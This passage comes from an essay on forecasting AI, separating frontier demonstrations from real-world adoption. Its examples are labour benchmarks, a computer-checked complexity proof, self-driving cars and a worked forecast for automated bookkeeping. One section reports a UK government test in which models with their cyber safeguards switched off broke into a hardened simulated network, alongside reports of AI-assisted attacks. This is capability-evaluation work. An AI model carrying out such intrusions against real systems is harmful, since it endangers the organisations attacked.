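| Epoch AI's own work: requirements met by the best model | 65%, October 2026 | about 82%, November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0: best score | 45.5%, October 2026 | 49.1%, November 2026 |
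| Time experienced developers need for a task when they may use AI | 19% longer, early 2025 | 18% shorter, from August 2025 |

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of the four to an ordinary commercial decision. It includes projects in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The testers had also improved the scaffold, so some of the gain since 2025 came from better testing. Most of it probably didn't, because Epoch AI found that the top scores were still below 5% after an earlier improvement in elicitation. Even at 15.8%, a client would have had reason to prefer the professional's work on about five projects out of six.

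In November, Hong repeated Epoch's test with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the invented task with ten independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 65% to 82% would raise the chance of meeting them all from about 1% to 14%. On Epoch's own tasks, none of the six models met its standard for employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, so it is doubtful that they could replace a human reviewer.

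The gain on FrontierCode 2.0 was smaller. Anthropic reported Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The two results are only a few weeks apart and come from different testers, so they are weak evidence about any trend.

Developer speed is the only measure in the table that includes the cost of dealing with failures. If a developer needs H hours to do a task alone and R hours to instruct an agent and review its work, and the work is acceptable with probability p, then trying the agent first takes an average of

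R + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if p is greater than R/H. For a one-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, the average is 50 minutes if instruction and review take 20 minutes, but 65 minutes if they take 35. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes a failed attempt is worthless, when a developer can often repair it, but it still shows how a fairly capable agent can slow people down.

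METR found such a slowdown in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their impressions were as unreliable as the forecasts Cole and colleagues later got from AI agents.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and others had withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Both experiments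 predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

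## Uses in which a single success is enough

The developers in METR's trials lost time whenever an AI agent's work failed, because they had to read it before they could reject it. A mathematician who wants to prove one theorem needs only one correct proof. If a computer can reject the failed attempts, it hardly matters that there were ninety-nine of them before the correct one, and nobody has to prove the theorem again. This is a serious objection to discounting record demonstrations, because for some purposes the demonstrated result is all the user needs.

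A single success is enough if people can check the result cheaply and can keep or copy it once they have it. Plenty of results meet only half of this condition, or none of it:

| Result | Cheap to check? | Can people keep or copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate drug | No, trials take years | Yes, as a formula |
| Record flight | Yes | No, the next traveller needs another flight |
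| Medical advice | Often not | No, the next patient is different |

If each attempt costs a, including checking the result, and succeeds independently with probability p, the first success costs a/p on average. At $100 per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $10,000. This comes to $1 each if 10,000 people share the result, but $10,000 each if every user needs a new success. Retrying helps only if p is above zero, and for some problems a model's p is zero.

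The check has to be accurate as well as cheap. If it wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, the share of accepted results that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of attempts succeed and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about half of the accepted results are wrong. If the check wrongly accepts only one failure in 10,000, that share falls to about 1%. Rarer successes therefore need a more reliable check. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked reliably.

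### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work.

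Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, sets out the conjecture and the result. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

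The coefficient of n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c, which refutes the hypothesis.

The multiplier shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant in the O, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and reaches 0.5 only when n is a 78-digit number. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used the paper's own parameters to show, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the better of the two versions tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

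The algorithm is worthless by the standard of deployed performance, but that hardly counts against it. Researchers cared about the hypothesis because other results depended on it. For instance, they had shown that if it is true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. Such conclusions have now lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they could still be true. The refutation also leaves the larger question of P versus NP open and gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem.

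### How a private model changed public knowledge

People outside OpenAI could learn that the hypothesis was false without access to the model or trust in it, because OpenAI released the proof along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. Szeider checked this statement and found that it correctly states the intended result. Such a check takes far less work than refereeing a whole proof. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

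By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Anthropic had released a paper on the refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. O'Donnell and Kintali accepted a weaker bound than the best possible to make the argument easier to follow, and Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's version. Within days, any specialist could read and teach a result that came from a private model, whereas going from a Mach 2 fighter to a Mach 2 airliner took 18 years.

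Learning the answer can be valuable even without the details. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch says he believes several similar conjectures partly because lots of people had looked for fast algorithms and failed, which he calls worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Such a belief can discourage people from looking. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood made that point about another conjecture that OpenAI's AI disproved. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people had probably made less progress because they thought the conjecture was true.

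In September, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 OpenAI agents, also running on a model the public could not use, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Lean had checked that result too.

Models can produce these successes while failing on most of the problems they are given. OpenAI's release of 6 October settled 372 open problems, but *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. OpenAI said the earlier ten results cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. If nine in ten had failed, each solved problem would have cost under $20,000, which is still cheap for a question on which there had been no progress in a decade.

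Understanding is harder to copy than a proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Readers of a proof also don't gain the ability to find the next one, which stays with whoever has the model.

### The hardest UK test network

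Someone attacking a computer network may also need only one way in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers already accept repeated failure, because attempts are cheap and a few successes are enough to make a profit. They can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and they can keep and copy stolen data indefinitely.

Failure can cost an attacker more than it costs a mathematician, however, because it may alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise has a probability q of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

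p / (p + q)

where q is measured, like p, as a share of all attempts. If p is 5% and nobody is watching, a patient attacker will get in eventually. If q is 20%, the chance is only one in five. Defenders can also close a route after an attack, so an attacker can't count on reusing it.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on the hardest simulated company network it had built. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

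| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline come from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long, but all 12 runs succeeded, so luck explains little of the result. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

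The test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, and the network had no active defenders, which makes q in the formula zero. All the runs used the same network, so the results give a good estimate of how reliably the models could break into that network but are a much weaker guide to what share of real companies' networks they could break into.

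Even so, AISI found a large advance in a short time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. Best-case testing is useful as an early warning because a hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on security can't wait for evidence that ordinary criminals have the same ability.

### What attackers were using

A week before AISI's result, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Their tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not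 let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

So the harm the NCSC had observed came from ordinary tools, used more often, against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. AISI's test could not have measured this rise, and it is not evidence that attackers could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did. On the day AISI published its result, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency's two statements are consistent, because in November it was describing attacks that had taken place, and in December it was responding to what had become feasible.

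Evidence of harm can also arrive late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of weaknesses AI was helping to uncover. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September. A forecaster who concluded in early November, from the lack of a reported rise, that attackers weren't using the technology would have been wrong.

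Tests of frontier models give some guidance on what attackers will have later. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If that lag held, an open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was tested in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. But AISI based the estimate on progress up to February 2026 and warned that it does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then. The current lag has not ended, so its length is unknown.

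### The first Moon landing

In 1961, President John F. Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. Other countries could check the result, since the Soviet Union could track the flight and laboratories in many countries examined the rocks. The United States had most wanted to be first, so one successful landing was enough even if later missions failed.

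Five more crews landed by December 1972, and nobody has landed since. Pan Am's waiting list for passenger flights to the Moon had grown to more than 90,000 names, but none of those people went. Kennedy's goal did not depend on passenger travel, so a forecaster asked in 1961 whether it would be met could ignore adoption and judge only what NASA could achieve with its best equipment, an enormous budget and a few attempts.

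NASA needed more reliability than a mathematician does, because a failed Moon landing could have killed the crew and ended the programme, while a failed attempt at a proof only wastes some computing time. One success was enough to meet the goal, but NASA could not get it by trying a hundred times, so engineers tested the parts and flew rehearsals, including Apollo 10, before attempting a landing.

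### Which forecasts should use the frontier directly

The frontier is the right guide to whether anyone will settle a mathematical question, find a design that a computer can fully check, or reach a goal that only has to be reached once. Such forecasts should allow for many attempts, large budgets and unreleased models. A chart of public models or a success rate for a single attempt would underestimate the chance of success.

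Predicting that some famous mathematical problem will be solved is much easier than predicting which one. If each of 20 such problems has an independent 5% chance of being solved next year, any particular one will probably stay open, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will be solved.

The people who control the most advanced technology must also want the result. OpenAI wanted to settle open problems and published its proofs, and the US government wanted to reach the Moon. Most criminals do not have the strongest models with the safeguards off. Defenders can therefore use frontier tests to learn what to prepare for, but a forecast of the number of attacks next year should start from the tools attackers already have.

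## Forecasting AI's frontier and its use separately

Most forecasts about AI concern regular use by many people, which requires more than a single success. Self-driving cars are a good test of such forecasts, because engineers have been demonstrating them for more than thirty years.

### Self-driving cars

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan. It steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, later ran contests for vehicles with nobody aboard. In 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles of desert. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 six finished a course of about 60 miles through a mock town with moving traffic.

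Google hired several of the contestants and began the project that became Waymo. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. He was right in a narrow sense, since volunteers in Phoenix began riding in Waymo's cars in 2017 with an employee at the wheel.

Forecasts of widespread use did much worse. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would nearly end in major American cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service, which started in 2025, was small and had an employee in the passenger seat.

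Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, but most of the cars still had an employee at the wheel. It opened a service without one to the general public in October 2020. The lag to that date depends heavily on which demonstration a forecaster counts from:

| Demonstration | What it left out | Years to driverless public service |
|---|---|---|
| Coast-to-coast drive, 1995 | Accelerator and brakes | 25 |
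| Desert race, 2005 | Ordinary traffic, passengers | 15 |
| Mock town, 2007 | Pedestrians, public roads, passengers | 13 |
| Blind passenger alone in a Google car in Austin, 2015 | A regular service | 5 |

None of these demonstrations could show that the cars were safe enough. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars match that rate, a company would need to drive them about 250 million miles without a death, almost two million times the length of the 2005 course. Only a large fleet in regular service is likely to cover that distance.

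Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The company says they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. It now provides more than half a million rides a week. The service operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

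Wide availability is still a long way off. Even within those cities, Waymo serves only certain zones, which it was expanding by nearly 250 square miles in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The average ride in California is 4.25 miles. If that holds elsewhere, half a million rides a week would total about 110 million miles a year, roughly 1/30,000 of the distance Americans drive.

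Use is also hard to extrapolate. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025 and was providing 400,000 a week by February 2026. At the same growth rate, it would have reached over 900,000 a week by mid-November. The number of cities grew much faster than rides, so a forecaster who tracked cities would have been more optimistic.

State data show more clearly what the service involves. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But between July and September, nearly half the miles Waymo drove in California had no passenger aboard. The driverless service also still needed people, as remote staff helped stopped cars about four times for every 100 rides over the same months.

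Deployed performance, unlike a record, can also fall. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into an active construction zone. Nusca reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. Thirty-one years earlier, a minivan had steered itself across the country, largely on highways. The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's crash figures, since a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly.

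### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts about AI models have tended to underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Todd also scored his own forecasts. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

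| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
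| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

The last two rows of the table concern use, which also grew faster than most forecasters expected, though their error was smaller than for the frontier. FrontierMath scores reached 94% more than three years before Todd had expected 97%, while revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also predicted, correctly so far, that AI would have no large effect on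 employment or GDP.

Revenue is good evidence of use because customers are spending their own money. It doesn't show how many customers there are or whether they get their money's worth. Annualised revenue also extrapolates from a recent period to a full year, so it is higher than a growing company's actual sales for the past twelve months. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so revenue can exceed every forecast with little effect on GDP.

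Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on new ones.

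Todd traces his other errors mainly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. That mistake affected several forecasts, so the rows of the table are not independent evidence that forecasters are always too cautious. He also mostly compares single estimates with results, which is weak evidence of whether forecasters had the right amount of confidence.

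Results from other collections of forecasts are more mixed. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) points the other way from Todd's scoring. It had settled five predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The successful prediction was about a demonstration, while these two were about use. But five predictions are a very small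 sample, and the site picks the loudest public ones, which tend to be bold.

In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. The combined revenue of two companies can still beat the superforecasters' estimate when one of them misses a more ambitious projection.

### What counts as adoption

Official surveys measure the share of firms that use AI rather than revenue. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about AI in any business function instead, the share jumped to about 17%, and it was about 18% in early 2026. Most of that rise came from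 the new wording, so a trend line through the old and new figures would greatly exaggerate the speed of adoption.

In the EU in 2025, about 55% of large firms used AI, compared with about 17% of small ones. In an economy with 90 small firms of 20 workers each and ten large firms of 500 each, those rates would mean that 21% of firms use AI but that these firms employ 45% of workers, many of whom may never use AI themselves.

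Surveys of individuals show another gap, between how many people use AI and how much they use it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, and about 37% of workers used it at work. But workers used it during only 5.7% of all working hours, probably the figure in Todd's comparison.

Adoption curves differ depending on whether they count firms that have ever used AI, firms that use it weekly, or firms that have reorganised work around it. The share that have ever used AI can hardly fall, since a firm that tries it once and gives up still counts, but the share using it weekly can. Reorganisation takes longer because a firm has to change jobs, checks and responsibilities, and most firms will want some experience with AI first.

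An invented example shows how far apart the curves can be. Suppose each year 30% of the firms that have never used AI try it, and half of all firms that have tried it are weekly users a year later. Suppose also that each year 10% of the weekly users that have not yet reorganised do so.

| Year | Has used it | Uses it weekly | Has reorganised work around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
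| 2 | 51% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 26% | 2% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 4% |
| 5 | 83% | 38% | 7% |

By year 5 the first curve is flattening and the last is still speeding up. A forecaster who looked at only one of them might think adoption was nearly over or had barely begun, depending on the curve.

American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, often to turn the same overhead shafts that steam engines had turned. The large productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. Software firms may be at a similar early stage with AI. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger cited a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

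### What sets the pace

The lag could stay long even if models keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but argue that the slow pace of change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think the useful question is how to make the trials faster.

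In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected adoption to trail invention by decades in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

Other forecasters expect AI to shorten the lag between frontier capability and use. If AI automates AI research, better models arrive sooner, and they may need less help from people. Capable agents could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old software, rewriting procedures and training staff. A firm that can hire an AI worker much as it hires a person might not have to reorganise first. New firms built around AI could also take customers from slower ones.

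*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast of automated research. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% rate, the same steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these steps further, not counting any speedup from automated research.

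Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's account. The grades show that the scenario predicted ordinary fast progress well, but they cover the years before the predicted burst of automated research, so we can't yet tell whether it is right about the burst.

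Both camps expect test scores to rise quickly, so more high scores won't settle the argument. Checking the predictions in the table would help. They follow from the two camps' arguments, although neither camp has endorsed all of them.

| Evidence | If organisations set the pace | If AI shortens the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a demonstration to wide use | Stays long, especially where mistakes are dangerous | Shrinks with each generation of models |
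| Firms with the same models | Get very different results, depending on how they have changed their work | Get increasingly similar results, because agents do the adapting |
| AI research | Speeds up mainly where results are easy to check | Speeds up overall, even if computing power grows more slowly |
| Simpler rules or approvals, with no new model | Use rises sharply | Use rises little until a better model arrives |

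Self-driving cars fit the middle column and AI revenue fits the last one better, perhaps because they are different kinds of product. A chatbot reaches a new customer through a web browser, and a wrong answer is usually harmless. A driverless taxi company has to buy cars, prepare for each new area and satisfy regulators. If that is the reason, the overall pace will depend on how much of the economy resembles each product.

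For AI research itself, Kapoor and colleagues cite their own test, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Those who expect faster progress can reply that an early failure is weak evidence of what models will do a year later. Todd's record in mathematics, where he expected such a gap, is a reason to take that reply seriously.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can avoid choosing between these views by estimating the demonstration date, the chance of adoption and the lag separately. An example task is closing a small company's monthly accounts, which means matching bank records, recording unpaid bills and correcting errors.

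Costa argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a variable that tracks progress towards it and a threshold. Here the demonstration is an AI agent closing the accounts of 20 companies it has not seen before, with outside accountants finding nothing to correct in at least 19. Use begins when a quarter of US companies with fewer than 50 employees have an AI agent close their accounts every month without a person redoing the work.

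Suppose the job takes a skilled person 16 hours. The best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, but their horizon at 95% success would be only 11 to 53 minutes, based on the two slopes calculated earlier from METR's results. That horizon would have to double between 4.2 and 6.5 times to reach 16 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months from November 2026, this points to a demonstration between February and October 2028. METR's tasks are mostly software, though, and company records are messier, so the forecast should give considerable weight to later dates.

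The **chance of adoption** is the probability that use ever reaches the threshold, given a successful demonstration. It is below 100% because insurers or tax authorities might insist on a human accountant, or owners might want one anyway. New software could also remove the need for a monthly close.

Firms already keep their accounts on computers, which suggests a shorter lag between demonstration and use than for driverless cars. But an error can lead to a tax penalty, and owners may wait to see how other firms get on, so the forecast range for the lag should be wide.

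If the demonstration has probability d₁ of coming at time t₁, d₂ of coming at t₂ and so on, then

chance of use by T = p × [d₁ × F(T − t₁) + d₂ × F(T − t₂) + ...]

As in the aircraft example, p is the chance that adoption ever happens, and F is the share of lags that have ended after a given number of years. All the inputs below are illustrative. The calculation assumes each demonstration happens at the end of its period, which makes the results slightly too low.

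| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by the end of 2028 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Demonstration in 2029–30 | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Demonstration in 2031–33 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Demonstration later or never | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of adoption at all | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Lag of at most 1 year | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Lag of at most 3 years | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| Lag of at most 6 years | 20% | 45% | 80% |
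| Lag of at most 8 years | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **In use by the end of 2031** | **under 1%** | **6%** | **32%** |
| **In use by the end of 2036** | **7%** | **27%** | **68%** |

For 2036, the central result is 70% × (40% × 60% + 25% × 45% + 20% × 20%), or 27%. The same forecaster gives the demonstration an 85% chance by the end of 2033. Quoting only the 85% figure would mislead most readers about how small companies will do their accounts.

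Changing one part of the forecast at a time shows where more research would help. With the other parts at their central values, moving from the slow to the fast demonstration dates raises the 2036 result from 21% to 34%. The same change raises it from 20% to 33% for the chance of adoption, and from 13% to 47% for the lag. If the forecaster knew that the demonstration would come at the end of 2028, the central result would rise only to 42%. With these inputs, a study of how small companies choose accounting services would help more than another benchmark.

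The slow and fast results are scenarios, not the ends of a confidence interval. Most of the gap between them comes from changing every assumption in the same direction. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own adoption would consider that realistic, since they think an early demonstration makes a short lag more likely. Those who expect organisations to set the pace of adoption might combine the fast demonstration dates with the slow lag, which gives 16% for 2036 if the chance of adoption stays at 70%.

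The estimates should also change as time passes. Suppose the demonstration comes at the end of 2028 and use still hasn't reached the threshold eight years later. On the central inputs, the chance that it ever will is

p × (1 − F(8)) / (1 − p × F(8)) = 0.7 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.6)

which is about 48%, down from 70% at the time of the demonstration. The forecaster would have to lower the estimate even though no model had got any worse.
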